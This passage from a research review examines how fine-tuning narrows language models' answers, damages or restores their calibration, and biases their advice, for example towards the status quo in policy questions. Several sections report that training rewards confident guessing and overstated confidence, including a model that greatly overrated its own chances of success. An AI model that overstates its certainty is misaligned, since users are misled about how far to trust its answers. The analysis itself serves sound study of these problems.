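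A follow-up experiment by Fortier and colleagues shows that SFT can introduce convergence, although they conclude that it can only amplify it. When they repeated the sandwich metaphor five to seven times in the training data, the model learned it, and a dataset of millions of examples has plenty of room for such repetition. Their work also doesn't rule out that better data could help, because it tested the effect of single examples. Skobelev and colleagues used thousands of survey answers and brought models close to human levels of variety.

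They also made base models converge without any further training. When they asked the Llama base model to complete a metaphor about time, its comparisons ranged from a rubber band to a worm. When they put "Sure! Happy to help." in front of the same request, 87% of its answers compared time to a river. The Olmo 3 and Qwen3 base models chose a thief instead, in 85% and 76% of answers.

This fits the view of a base model as a mixture of writers whose weights depend on the context. Suppose that text in the style of a helpful assistant gives answers A, B and C 90%, 8% and 2% of the time, while other text gives them 50%, 30% and 20% of the time. If SFT teaches the model to put 95% of the weight on the assistant style, it will answer A 88% of the time, B 9% and C 3%, even though the split within each style hasn't changed.

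Samanta, Holtzman and West (2026), in *Towards Physical Intuitions for Alignment Dynamics*, describe a similar process in models' random choices. They gave Olmo 2 and Tülu 3 models 15 tasks that asked for random numbers, digits or die rolls, and worded each task in 100 ways. The base models' answers depended heavily on the wording, so one wording might produce mostly 7s and another mostly 1s. After SFT, all 100 wordings of a task gave nearly the same distribution, which closely resembled one the base model had already produced for some wording. Preference tuning then moved more probability onto that distribution's most common answers.

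The researchers searched 100 distributions for the best match, so they were likely to find some resemblance by chance. They also found no matching base distribution for open-ended requests such as metaphors, and the concentration after SFT did not appear as expected for numbers between 1 and 500. But rewording a request could change the base model's spread of answers, and it made almost no difference after SFT. This loss of sensitivity to wording is important in its own right, and a test that repeats a single prompt would miss it.

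It makes little difference to the person asking whether SFT created the preference for A or brought out an existing one. Premise 2 requires only that models move towards typical answers, and nearly all of these studies find that they do, though Liu's test detected no significant overall loss of variety in Tülu 3.

### Why reasoning seems both to matter and not to matter

Written-out reasoning might also narrow answers, but the two main studies appear to disagree. Karouzos and colleagues made the Think models answer without reasoning by giving them an empty reasoning section to continue from, and report that this restored no diversity. Parikh turned reasoning off in 25 hybrid models, which can work with or without it. Their average surprisal rose from 1.54 bits with the usual settings to 2.10 with reasoning off, and 22 of the 25 gave more conventional answers when they reasoned.

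The Olmo result has more exceptions than that description suggests. When the final Think model wrote without reasoning, the mean distance between its summaries of online posts doubled from 0.161 to 0.323, close to the base model's 0.353. The distance also rose from 0.091 to 0.220 for one set of news summaries and from 0.092 to 0.167 for another. But the summaries also got worse. On the first news set, a judging model preferred summaries written with reasoning to the reference summaries 98% of the time, and those written without it only 50% of the time. More varied errors could explain much of the increase in distance. On contested values, the distance hardly changed, rising from 0.091 to 0.102.

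The rest of the conflict may come from the studies measuring different things. Surprisal measures distinctiveness, while Karouzos and colleagues measured output diversity. If reasoning moved a model from always saying "pine" to always saying "oak", its answers would become more conventional but no less varied. But models with high surprisal tend to give more varied answers, so reasoning may have reduced diversity in the hybrid models as well.

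The difference in tasks could also matter. A model that reasons about which tree to name may consider several and settle on the one that everybody would recognise, whereas a page of advice leaves room for many small choices. Developers train hybrid models to answer with and without reasoning, but the Think models had no such training, so removing their reasoning put them in an unfamiliar situation. Measuring distinctiveness and diversity in hybrid models, on requests for advice, would show which explanation is right.

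### How far open models speak for frontier ones

All of this checkpoint evidence comes from models with 3 to 70 billion weights, and the fullest study used only one size. The Olmo 2 results show that even a modest change in size can alter which stage removes more variety. Parikh acknowledges attributing frontier models' behaviour to SFT by analogy.

Absolute figures are also hard to compare across different ways of running a model. Parikh ran the final version of Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Lightning locally in compressed form and measured a surprisal of 3.57 bits, but the same model scored 1.90 bits through a commercial service. Comparisons between training stages are more reliable when the researcher runs every stage the same way.

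Large companies' released models show similar concentration. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026), GPT-5.4 chose 73 in 11% of its attempts to pick a random integer between 1 and 100, eleven times as often as it should have. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was asked to sample from seven described distributions, and for six of them it gave the same answer every time. Newer models have replaced both, but the census includes releases as recent as GPT-6.1 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, and its 87 models from major labs were at least as concentrated as the full set. These results don't show which stage of training was responsible. Frontier companies may also use far more reinforcement learning than the Allen Institute did. RLVR had little effect on Olmo 3's diversity on average, but it removed 37% of the Instruct line's diversity on school mathematics, so using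 more of it could have a larger effect.

Two DeepSeek models, v3-0324 and v3.2, provide the closest thing to a comparison of training stages in a very large model. According to Parikh, they descend from the same pretraining run and differ in their later training. The older model, v3-0324, gave the same answer all eight times in 35 of the 96 categories, and v3.2 did so in only 7. Surprisal was 1.61 bits for v3-0324 and 3.23 bits for v3.2. Later training therefore made a large difference at that scale too, and in this case the newer model's training produced more variety.

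## Calibration and how fine-tuning changes it

A model that has lost nearly all variety in its answers can still be a good adviser if it makes clear how likely its answer is to be wrong. This requires good calibration, which fine-tuning may damage.

### Measuring calibration

Suppose a model answers 100 questions. It gives 50 of the answers with 90% confidence, and 40 of those are right. It gives the other 50 with 60% confidence, and 30 of those are right. Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts the answers into bins by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by the size of each bin:

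$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\big|\text{acc}(B_m)-\text{conf}(B_m)\big|$$

Here $|B_m|$ is the number of answers in bin $m$ and $N$ is the total. The gap is 0.1 for the answers given with 90% confidence and zero for those given with 60%, so the ECE is 0.05. If the same 70 right answers and 30 wrong ones had all been given with 95% confidence, the ECE would be 0.25.

A model can get a perfect ECE without distinguishing its right answers from its wrong ones, simply by giving 70% confidence every time. The Brier score makes this harder to hide. It is the average squared difference between the confidence $p_i$ and the outcome $y_i$, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

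$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i (p_i - y_i)^2$$

A lower Brier score is better, and always giving 50% confidence scores 0.25. A third measure, AUROC, depends only on the order of the confidence values. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. An AUROC of 0.5 means that confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones no better than chance.

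| Confidence in the 100 answers | ECE | Brier | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% for half, 60% for half | 0.05 | 0.205 | 0.62 |
| 70% for all | 0 | 0.210 | 0.50 |
| 95% for all | 0.25 | 0.273 | 0.50 |

If an answer has a probability $q$ of being right, the expected Brier score for giving it confidence $p$ is

$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q)$$

which is lowest when $p$ equals $q$. A forecaster therefore can't improve the expected score by exaggerating or by hedging.

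Researchers can measure a model's confidence from its token probabilities, from a percentage it states, or from hedges such as "probably". A model can be well calibrated on one of these measures and badly calibrated on another. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) points out that users see only the text.

### Confidence is not spread

Suppose a model has correctly learned that the answer to some question is yes with a probability of 80%. It could convey this in several ways. The table gives the expected Brier score for a user who asks once and takes the reply literally:

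| What the model answers | Output diversity | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| "Probably, about 80%" every time | None | 0.16 |
| "Yes" every time | None | 0.20 |
| "Yes" 80% of the time, "no" 20% | Some | 0.32 |

An ideal base model would give the varied answers, which are the worst advice because they are wrong 32% of the time. A model that always answers "yes" is wrong 20% of the time.

A commenter on *Mysteries of mode collapse* made much the same point about text-davinci-002, the model that janus had found repetitive. The commenter said the developers wanted the model to answer "Probably" every time, rather than divide its answers between "Yes" and "No", but doubted that the model was good enough to do this and expected it to answer "Yes" every time instead. Another reader regretted that RLHF had reduced the plurality of human goals in the model's output. The reply was that drawing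 a goal at random represents that plurality poorly, and that it would be better to let users choose the goal or to combine several.

Collapse onto a single answer does little harm to a user who wants one best estimate, as long as that answer is the most likely one and the wording still conveys how uncertain it is. If answer A is right half the time, a model that always recommends A with 95% confidence instead of 50% worsens its expected Brier score from 0.25 to 0.45, and the user has no reason to consider alternatives. Collapse also does harm when the user needs a range of options, for example to pick the best of ten plans.

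Sharpening a model's answers directly damages the calibration of its answer probabilities. In the earlier example of typicality bias, preference tuning raised A's probability from 50% to 96.6%, which is about 47 percentage points too high if read as confidence. The model's stated confidence doesn't have to become less accurate in the same way, because a model that almost always picks A can still write that the odds are about even.

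### What post-training does to confidence

OpenAI's report on GPT-4 showed that RLHF had harmed the model's calibration. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found no calibration results in the published reports for nine more recent models and model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. The current evidence on how training affects calibration therefore comes from open models.

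*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared base and fine-tuned versions of six Llama, Qwen and Gemma models on MMLU, a large multiple-choice test, using the probabilities of the four answer letters as the model's confidence. The average expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.06 for the base models and 0.19 for the fine-tuned ones, and it reached 0.22 when the fine-tuned models were prompted in their usual chat format. Accuracy rose by nearly five percentage points over the same steps.

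When the researchers asked the models how confident they were, in three different ways, the fine-tuned chat version still had a higher ECE than the base model in all 18 comparisons. However, they asked about every option in turn, and three out of four options were wrong. A model that expressed full confidence in every option would have an ECE of 0.75, so these figures partly measure how readily a model agrees, rather than misplaced confidence in the answer it would have chosen itself.

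The models were also more confident in answers presented as their own. When the same answer appeared in the assistant's message instead of the user's, average confidence was 16 to 27 percentage points higher, depending on how the researchers asked. Someone who wants a more cautious estimate may get one by presenting the model's answer as their own suggestion and asking how likely it is to be right.

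Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *BaseCal*, separated the stages of training. They had three checkpoints of a 7-billion-weight Olmo 2 model answer general-knowledge questions from a set called TriviaQA in free text. Their token-based confidence was the average probability of the tokens in the answer. The ECE changed as follows:

| Checkpoint | Token probabilities | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
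| After SFT | 0.163 | 0.300 |
| After DPO | 0.196 | 0.227 |
| After RLVR | 0.212 | 0.205 |

Token probabilities became less reliable at each stage, as expected if training sharpens them, while stated confidence became more reliable. Measuring only one of these would therefore have been misleading about the other.

When Tan and colleagues measured confidence in the finished model's answers using the base model's probabilities for the same words, the ECE fell from 0.212 to 0.027. They got nearly the same result (0.031) without running the base model, by training a simple linear map from the finished model's internal state to the base model's. Much of the information about which answers were doubtful had therefore survived fine-tuning, even though the output probabilities no longer reflected it. On a harder question set, Natural Questions, the ECE was still 0.230 with the base model's probabilities,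 compared with 0.440 with the finished model's own.

Longer reinforcement learning can push confidence even higher. Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, trained Qwen3-8B with RLVR and tested it on problems from a 2024 mathematics competition. The model's average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. A version of expected calibration error (ECE) that counts only overconfident bins rose from 0.312 to 0.362, although the training improves accuracy.

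Ma and colleagues call this a structural consequence of RLVR, and offer a proof that the best solution puts all the probability on a single correct answer. But a model that divides its probability among several correct answers earns the same reward, so that solution is only one of the best. Their stronger argument is that if a model's more confident attempts tend to be the correct ones, training that shifts probability towards correct attempts also raises average confidence. In a model that is already overconfident, this makes calibration worse unless accuracy rises at least as fast as confidence.

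### Restoring calibration with more SFT

Accuracy does sometimes keep up. Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, took a Qwen3 model with 4 billion weights, whose developers had already trained it with reinforcement learning, and trained copies of it further in three ways on the same data:

| Further training | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.2% | 0.163 | 0.806 |
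| Reinforcement learning | 80.6% | 0.135 | 0.809 |
| DPO | 81.3% | 0.117 | 0.785 |
| SFT | 82.0% | 0.034 | 0.879 |

Xie and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning and DPO made confidence less reliable, but calibration error (ECE) fell under both. Only the lower AUROC after DPO supports their conclusion. Their result for SFT is much clearer, and one would expect it from a method that copies the frequencies in its examples.

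This seems to conflict with the Olmo 2 results, where stated confidence was worst calibrated right after SFT. The difference probably comes from the training examples. Xie and colleagues included questions that asked whether a given answer was correct, so the model learned directly when to reply "yes" and when to reply "no". Ordinary SFT examples mostly show good answers. People who know an answer usually write it confidently, and a model that copies their tone will sound confident even where its own knowledge is poor.

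The choice of training examples also affected accuracy. On a set of school mathematics problems, training on the original solutions cut accuracy from 92.5% to 83.1%, while training on the model's own correct solutions raised it to 94.6%. All the tests came from the same seven tasks as the training data, so the low expected calibration error (ECE) may not carry over to other subjects.

Better calibration made the model's confidence more useful for deciding when to look up documents. Xie and colleagues let the model do so whenever its confidence fell below a threshold. Before the extra SFT, raising the threshold from 10% to 90% increased the share of questions that triggered a lookup only from 25% to 31%, because nearly all the confidence scores were close to 0% or 100%. Afterwards, the scores included more intermediate values, and looking up documents for 58% of questions gave 95% of the accuracy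 gain from doing so for all of them.

### Why training rewards confident guessing

Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". According to Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, Kalai and colleagues pointed out in 2025 that this makes a blind guess strictly better than abstaining. Suppose a model's best answer has a 20% chance of being right. Guessing earns 0.2 points on average and abstaining earns none. If a wrong answer instead lost three points, guessing would average 0.2 − 0.8 × 3 = −2.2 points, and it would beat abstaining only when the chance of being right exceeded 75%.

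Developers who choose training methods by benchmark scores therefore favour models that guess. RLVR builds the same incentive into training itself, because a lucky guess gets the same reward whether the model presents it as certain or as a guess. RLHF can be worse, because it may reward a confident tone directly. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues cite Leng and colleagues (2025), who found that reward models often favour confident answers whether or not they are correct.

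### Training that rewards honest confidence

One remedy is to make the model state its confidence and add a Brier score to the reward. Damani and colleagues introduced a method of this kind in 2025, called reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR). Suppose a correct answer earns 1, and the stated confidence $p$ earns a further $1-(p-y)^2$. For an answer with a probability $q$ of being right, the expected reward is then

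$$q + 1 - (p-q)^2 - q(1-q) = 1 + q^2 - (p-q)^2$$

The last term is zero only when the confidence is accurate, and $q^2$ rewards the model for choosing the answer most likely to be right. Without the separate point for correctness, a model could earn the full reward by giving an answer that was certain to be wrong and stating 0% confidence in it.

This reward corrects overconfidence but does not increase diversity. In the example with three positions, a model can earn at most 1.25 for recommending A, 1.09 for B and 1.04 for C. It therefore maximizes its reward by recommending A every time, with 50% confidence.

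Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026), in *CALIBER*, compared RLCR with plain RLVR and with a method of their own, which has the model state its confidence both before and after it reasons. Training compares the earlier estimate with the share of the model's attempts at that question that succeed, and the later one with whether the particular answer is right. All the methods trained on mathematics. For a model with 30 billion weights, the results were:

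| Test | ECE: RLVR | ECE: RLCR | ECE: CALIBER | Accuracy: RLVR | Accuracy: RLCR | Accuracy: CALIBER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.162 | 0.029 | 0.022 | 83.3% | 82.6% | 81.7% |
| GPQA (advanced science) | 0.400 | 0.130 | 0.025 | 59.9% | 42.8% | 58.0% |
| TriviaQA | 0.418 | 0.144 | 0.111 | 57.4% | 56.2% | 57.0% |
| SimpleQA (hard facts) | 0.942 | 0.437 | 0.399 | 5.1% | 4.9% | 4.9% |

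Most of the gains carried over to subjects outside the training data. Accuracy usually fell only slightly, but RLCR lowered it by 17 percentage points on GPQA. In a smaller model, RLCR didn't lower GPQA accuracy at all, so the size of the drop is hard to predict. On SimpleQA, even the best method left the model badly overconfident. Finlay and colleagues also used the mathematics test to choose which checkpoint to report, so the mathematics results are probably a little too favorable.

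Plain RLVR made stated confidence less well calibrated in this study. The smaller model's ECE on GPQA rose from 0.419 to 0.609. It answered only 39% of those questions correctly, so it must have given almost every answer close to 100% confidence. RLVR often worsens the calibration of stated confidence, but not always, since in Olmo 2 it improved slightly during RLVR.

Ma and colleagues tried to avoid the loss of accuracy by splitting the reward. The reward for correctness applies to the tokens of the reasoning and answer, and the reward for calibration applies only to the tokens that state the confidence. Across five mathematics tests, this cut the ECE of Qwen3-8B from 0.435 to 0.128, and accuracy was about the same as with ordinary RLVR. Like ordinary RLVR, all of these methods depend on a checker, and there is none for most advice.

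### Frontier models in 2026

In tests, the leading companies' finished models are now overconfident on some tasks and underconfident on others, rather than consistently overconfident.

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, asked 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions and had them state their confidence. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best Brier scores, both 0.103, and Opus 4.6 was underconfident on all four types of question. Five models scored worse than the 0.1875 that a random guesser would get by giving 25% confidence each time. One human volunteer, with internet access and a minute per question, scored 0.105 despite answering only 70.5% correctly, against 82.7% for Gemini. The volunteer must therefore have been better at judging which answers to trust, though one person is a very small comparison group.

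*Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) found that two newer models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, scored worse than a constant forecast of 50% when they judged scientific evidence, although they distinguished stronger cases from weaker ones better than chance. The paper calls them underconfident because their probabilities were too low. A model can be underconfident in this sense and still be too sure that claims are false, for example if it gives a 10% chance to claims that hold up half the time. Training with proper scoring rules such as the Brier score substantially improved other models on the same task.

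In *Scalable Delphi* (2026), simulated expert panels built from GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 gave well-calibrated predictions of success rates on cybersecurity benchmarks. The calibration part of their pooled Brier score was only 0.006, equivalent to a typical gap of about 8 percentage points, although one benchmark supplied 95% of the data. Models can also be well calibrated but have little ability to tell likely outcomes from unlikely ones. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) reports an ECE of only 0.11 to 0.12 for frontier models that predicted misbehaviour from training data, but AUROCs across all 17 models tested ranged from 0.48 to 0.65, not far from chance.

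The evidence is less encouraging for forecasts of world events, which are closer to what people need from an adviser. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared three models with the combined forecasts of people on Metaculus, a prediction website. On the 414 questions in its clean set, the models' Brier scores (lower is better) were 0.212 to 0.248, against 0.100 for the Metaculus forecasts. The models tended to overestimate how likely events were. For example, events they gave about a 50% chance usually happened less than half the time.

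Overconfidence was greatest when a model predicted its own success. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra to choose open conjectures in geometry that it judged it had at least a 50% chance of settling. After the researchers removed unsuitable problems, 87 remained. The model gave itself an average chance of 61.7% on these but settled only nine (10.3%), for an ECE of 0.513. Because the model chose problems it rated highly, the sample probably favoured those it had overrated, so the gap may be smaller for problems someone else chooses.

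The ratings could still have helped a mathematician decide which problems to try first. The model settled 4 of the 17 problems that it had given at least a 75% chance, compared with 5 of the other 70. But anyone who took the percentages literally would have expected it to settle about 54 problems in total, rather than 9.

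## Whether the narrowing reaches opinions and advice

Fine-tuning makes a model's answers more alike, but a user loses little if only the phrasing has narrowed. Premise 3 is about judgement, meaning which positions a model takes, what it recommends, and how it weighs considerations. Opinion surveys are a good first test because when a model replies with just the letter of an option, any narrowing must be in its opinions rather than its phrasing.

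### Survey answers

Early research examined whose opinions the models resembled. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar et al., 2023) used OpinionQA, a set of about 1,500 questions from the Pew Research Center's surveys of Americans. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (Jo, 2026) cites the 2023 study's finding that fine-tuned models leaned left. *Large Language Models are Echo Chambers* (Nehring, Gabryszak et al., 2024) notes that the study also found conservative opinions on religion in otherwise left-leaning models.

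Jo treats this lean as an example of mode collapse, but a model can lean one way without narrowing. The model in the earlier example favoured C and still had a collision ratio of 1.00.

Later studies also looked at the spread of answers, many of them using silicon sampling, in which a model answers a survey as a particular person would. *Tastes without distinction* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviews this work. In one early success, GPT-3's simulated Americans had a 39.1% chance of voting for Mitt Romney in 2012, compared with 40.4% among the real respondents. Other researchers then found that simulated answers varied too little even where the averages were about right. This agrees with Skobelev and colleagues' finding that three of their four models had collision ratios well above 1 when answering surveys as members of a demographic group.

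Ma, Zhang and colleagues ran a much larger test on musical taste. They gave GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1 the age, sex, race, education, income and type of neighbourhood of each of 9,249 people from a 2012 American survey. The models answered whether each person liked each of 17 kinds of music, producing 554,940 simulated respondents. The simulated people liked more kinds of music than the real ones did. The models also caricatured the links between taste and gender or race, and showed class differences that no longer hold.

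*How Large Language Models Systematically Misrepresent American Climate Opinions* (2025) found the opposite error. Models made groups look too similar by overestimating climate concern among the less concerned and underestimating it among the more concerned. Their estimates also showed the same gender difference across racial and ethnic groups, which was accurate for White and Hispanic Americans but wrong for Black Americans. Models can therefore exaggerate differences between groups on one subject and understate them on another, so "narrowing" is too simple a description of these errors.

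These studies test how well a model imitates other people, which is different from testing its own judgement. A model with a poor idea of who likes bluegrass might still give good career advice. Such errors matter more when the advice depends on what other people think, as it does for a politician or a shopkeeper.

Jo's own experiment distinguishes between favoring the wrong answer and giving the wrong spread of answers. It compared the public's answers to OpinionQA with those of a small Llama 3.2 model, which had 1 billion weights and was already fine-tuned as an assistant. On one question, 53.8% of Americans called more spending on education a top priority, 34.0% called it important but not a top priority, 8.2% called it a lower priority, and 3.9% opposed it. A model that always chose "top priority" would agree with the majority but fail to reflect the views of the other 46%. Jo measured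 the mismatch by the Wasserstein distance, which multiplies the amount of probability that would have to move to make the two sets of answers match by how far it would have to move along the scale of options.

The average distance was 0.22. Choosing the single best temperature for all questions reduced it to 0.17, and choosing the best one for each question reduced it to 0.11. Temperature changes how concentrated a model's answers are but not the order in which it ranks the options, so about half of the mismatch came from concentration. Some of that gain is less impressive than it looks, because flattening a model's answers towards an even split also brings them closer to the public's when the model has the order wrong.

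Choosing a temperature for each question requires knowing the public's answers in advance. SFT on the survey results did nearly as well on questions the model had not seen, with a distance of 0.13. But a version that Jo trained on answers from the game show *Family Feud* lost some of its ability to write creatively.

### Two kinds of pluralism

Jo's target was to match the public's answers, but a model can represent many views in other ways. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, define distributional pluralism as a match between a model's repeated answers and those of a population $G$:

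$$\pi(y \mid x) = P_G(y \mid x)$$

Overton pluralism concerns a single answer. Its name comes from political science, where the Overton window is the range of ideas that the public considers acceptable. Sorensen and colleagues call an answer reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if a significant part of the population would agree with it. The window for a question $x$ is the set of all its reasonable answers,

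$$W(x) = \{\,y : y \text{ is a reasonable answer to } x\,\}$$

and an Overton-pluralistic reply covers the whole set.

If we ask our question a hundred times, a distributionally pluralistic model defends A about 50 times, B about 30 times and C about 20 times. An Overton-pluralistic model might give a hundred nearly identical replies that each set out A, B and C, so it would count as collapsed by the usual measures of diversity.

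Sorensen and colleagues consider Overton pluralism well suited to advice, because seeing several judgements side by side encourages people to deliberate. Distributional pluralism suits simulations of a population, such as a trial run of a survey. It requires choosing a population, and a model that matches that population will repeat its harmful opinions as often as its members hold them.

Overton answers also require someone to decide how much support makes a view reasonable. In our example, a 10% threshold includes all three positions, while a 25% threshold excludes C. The reply can also create false balance by giving C as much room as A. Sorensen and colleagues suggest stating how much support or certainty each view has. A reply that adds "about 50%, 30% and 20% of informed writers" gives the user information that they could get from a distributional model only by making hundreds of requests.

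### The case that variety has moved into each answer

*From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* (Lake, Choi and Durrett, 2024) makes the strongest reply to the claim that fine-tuning narrows a model's views. If fine-tuning replaces distributional pluralism, where different views appear across separate responses, with Overton pluralism, where a single response covers several views, then much of the variety that seems lost may still be there within each response. Lake, Choi and Durrett compared the base and chat versions of Llama 2 with 7 billion weights. They also tested the base model with a prompt containing a few example questions with good answers, which made it behave more like an assistant without further training.

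The models gave five answers to each of 434 yes-or-no questions on controversial topics and 50 open questions, many of which asked for suggestions or advice. GPT-4 rated the answers' helpfulness from 1 to 5. The similarity of two answers was the number of word stems they shared divided by the number in the two combined.

| Questions | Model | Average length in words | Similarity between answers | Helpfulness |
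|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controversial | Base | 37 | 0.17 | 2.21 |
| Controversial | Base with examples | 203 | 0.23 | 4.00 |
| Controversial | Chat | 412 | 0.36 | 4.78 |
| Open | Base | 149 | 0.11 | 3.08 |
| Open | Base with examples | 261 | 0.24 | 4.34 |
| Open | Chat | 552 | 0.34 | 4.94 |

The chat model's answers were more alike than the base model's, as expected. But when GPT-4 sorted the answers to the controversial questions into "yes", "no", "both" and "other", most of the base model's answers were "yes" or "no", while many more of the chat model's were "both", which is a rise in Overton pluralism. The chat model also took the same stance more consistently across its five attempts, which is a fall in distributional pluralism.

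Lake and colleagues then checked whether the chat model had lost useful content. For the open questions, they had GPT-4 rate how fully a chat answer covered each base answer. The base answers that were poorly covered were usually unhelpful. In one example, the base model answered an ordinary question with a block of computer data. Helpful base answers tended to make points that the chat answer also made.

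This is good evidence that similarity scores exaggerate the loss, but weaker evidence that no worthwhile view disappeared, because GPT-4 is itself a fine-tuned assistant and may rate an unfamiliar view as unhelpful. Length also partly explains the result. Five base answers to a controversial question come to about 185 words, less than half the length of one chat answer, so the chat model had much more room to mention both sides. Mentioning both sides is also not always an improvement, since one of the controversial questions asks whether there were dinosaurs on Noah's Ark.

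Llama 2 dates from 2023, and current models may behave differently. But the same kind of aggregation could explain part of the loss of variety that Karouzos and colleagues found on contested values in Olmo 3, because embedding distances can't distinguish sixteen replies that all defend position A from sixteen that all set out positions A, B and C.

### When the user asks for one recommendation

A manager who has read a fair summary of three strategies still has to choose one, and may well ask the model which. The model can't recommend one strategy and still give an Overton answer. If it recommends strategy A, any narrowness in its judgement can still affect the manager's decision, even though the summary was fair.

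Repeating the manager's question doesn't test this well, because a good adviser also gives the same advice on the same facts. It is more informative to change the facts. Let $X$ be the client's circumstances and $Y$ the recommendation. The amount that the advice depends on the circumstances is their mutual information,

$$I(X;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid X)$$

where $H(Y)$ is the entropy of the recommendations over all clients and $H(Y \mid X)$ is the average entropy when the same client asks repeatedly. Suppose half of all companies should compete on quality and half on price:

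| Adviser | Entropy for one client | Entropy over all clients | Mutual information | Right advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives each company what it needs | 0 bits | 1 bit | 1 bit | 100% |
| Always recommends quality | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits | 50% |
| Tosses a coin | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits | 50% |

The best adviser and the one that ignores its clients both have no output diversity, so a study that sent the same prompt a hundred times would give them the same score. Adding randomness to the second adviser would turn it into the third, which is no better. (Mutual information isn't enough either, since an adviser that always recommended the wrong strategy would also score 1 bit.) The best evidence on premise 3 therefore comes from studies that change the case and check whether the advice changes with it.

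### Strategic advice

Angelo Romasanta, Llewellyn Thomas and Levina tested this in business strategy. They asked leading models about seven common tensions, such as whether a company should differentiate its products or compete in a commodity market, and whether it should use technology to augment its workers or automate their jobs. The models mostly favoured differentiation, augmentation and long-term plans, whatever the company. The researchers called this "trendslop".

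IBTimes UK's *CEOs Around the World Are Getting the Same Generic Advice From AI* reports that the researchers sent tens of thousands of prompts to models including GPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. They varied the industry, wording and incentives in the prompts, but the core advice hardly changed. The models resembled the adviser in the table above that always recommends quality.

That is the clearest support for premise 3 from advice itself, but it has other possible explanations. Differentiation may be the better choice for most companies, and a fact about the industry should change the recommendation only if it bears on the choice. The names of the options are also loaded, because few managers would say they aspire to commoditisation or short-term thinking. People might give the same answers. The researchers compared the models to "a freshly minted MBA or junior consultant", in an article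 that Fortune (2026) quotes, and junior consultants also favour fashionable strategies. Experienced consultants' answers to the same prompts would be a fairer standard.

The result also does not identify which stage of training is responsible. IBTimes UK repeats the explanation that web text is full of such ideas, which would make the pattern a product of pretraining. Preference tuning could produce the same pattern if raters like advice that sounds modern and humane. Testing the base, SFT and DPO versions of an open model on the seven tensions would help decide between these explanations.

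*Can LLMs Be CEOs?* (2026) summarises other studies of strategy, which found that frontier models write coherent strategies but struggle to adapt them, respond to competitors and find a distinctive position in the market. A model may therefore tell nearly every company to differentiate itself but have trouble working out how a particular company should do so.

### Existing policies and new ones

Seth Wynes, Aarya Shah and Victoria Milardović of the University of Waterloo gave chatbots pairs of prompts that differed only in whether a policy already existed. In one pair, described in ScholarPeer's *Chatbots Lean Toward the Status Quo* (2026), a political staffer asks whether wind turbines should have to pause during bird migration, which would reduce the emissions they save by 1%. The chatbot advises against requiring the pause. When the pause is already policy and the staffer asks whether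 to repeal it, the same chatbot advises keeping it.

The researchers wrote 24 scenarios by combining four topics, three roles for the user and two phrasings. They varied the trade-off in each scenario from 1 to 100 percent in whole percentages, presenting the policy once as a new proposal and once as an existing one at each percentage. That made 4,800 prompts for each of six chatbots, or 28,800 in all. Another model sorted the replies, and one of the researchers checked a sample by hand.

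The chatbots backed the policy about 70% of the time when it already existed and about 34% of the time when it was new. Based on these averages, the odds of support were 4.5 times as high for existing policies. The study's estimate is higher, at 7.5 times, probably because it adjusts for differences between scenarios and models. Two newer models from 2026 showed the same pattern.

Some preference for existing policies is sensible, because repeal has drawbacks and a policy that has survived may have merits that a short prompt leaves out. But a gap of 36 percentage points between identical trade-offs is hard to justify on those grounds alone, and a user could notice it only by asking the question both ways.

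Part of the gap might come from a simpler tendency to answer "no". PsyPost reports on a separate study of moral dilemmas, in which models favoured inaction more strongly than people did and also leaned towards "no", even when a logically equivalent question called for "yes". In the turbine example, a model that merely preferred "no" would oppose both introducing the pause and repealing it, and so would a model that preferred the status quo. Asking whether to keep the pause, instead of whether to repeal it, would distinguish the two preferences.

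Status quo bias was much less clear in everyday advice. Chatbots suggested vegetarian or vegan dishes in 40% of recipes and heat pumps in 21% of answers about home heating, and the researchers saw no strong sign of the bias in either. They did find chatbots 4.1 times more likely to suggest an electric car to someone whose old car was electric, but they call that result tentative, and such a person may already own a charger. Only the policy prompts were tightly controlled, so the failure to find a clear bias in recipes and heating is weaker evidence than the bias found in policy answers.

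An earlier study of open-ended questions found a similar pattern to the policy results. Chatbots that proposed solutions to climate change favoured small policy changes over bold ones, according to The Daily Climate's *AI-generated climate solutions tend to favor small policy changes over bold action*. This is a fault only if bold action would work better, and people disagree about that.

The six chatbots supported some policies and rejected others, so their advice had not narrowed to a single recommendation. But it depended on a detail that should have mattered much less. This affects judgement and can't be explained by phrasing, so it supports the part of premise 3 about how models weigh considerations. However, it shows a bias towards convention rather than a loss of range, and like the study of strategy, it doesn't show that fine-tuning was the cause.

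### Collapse, reticence and agreement

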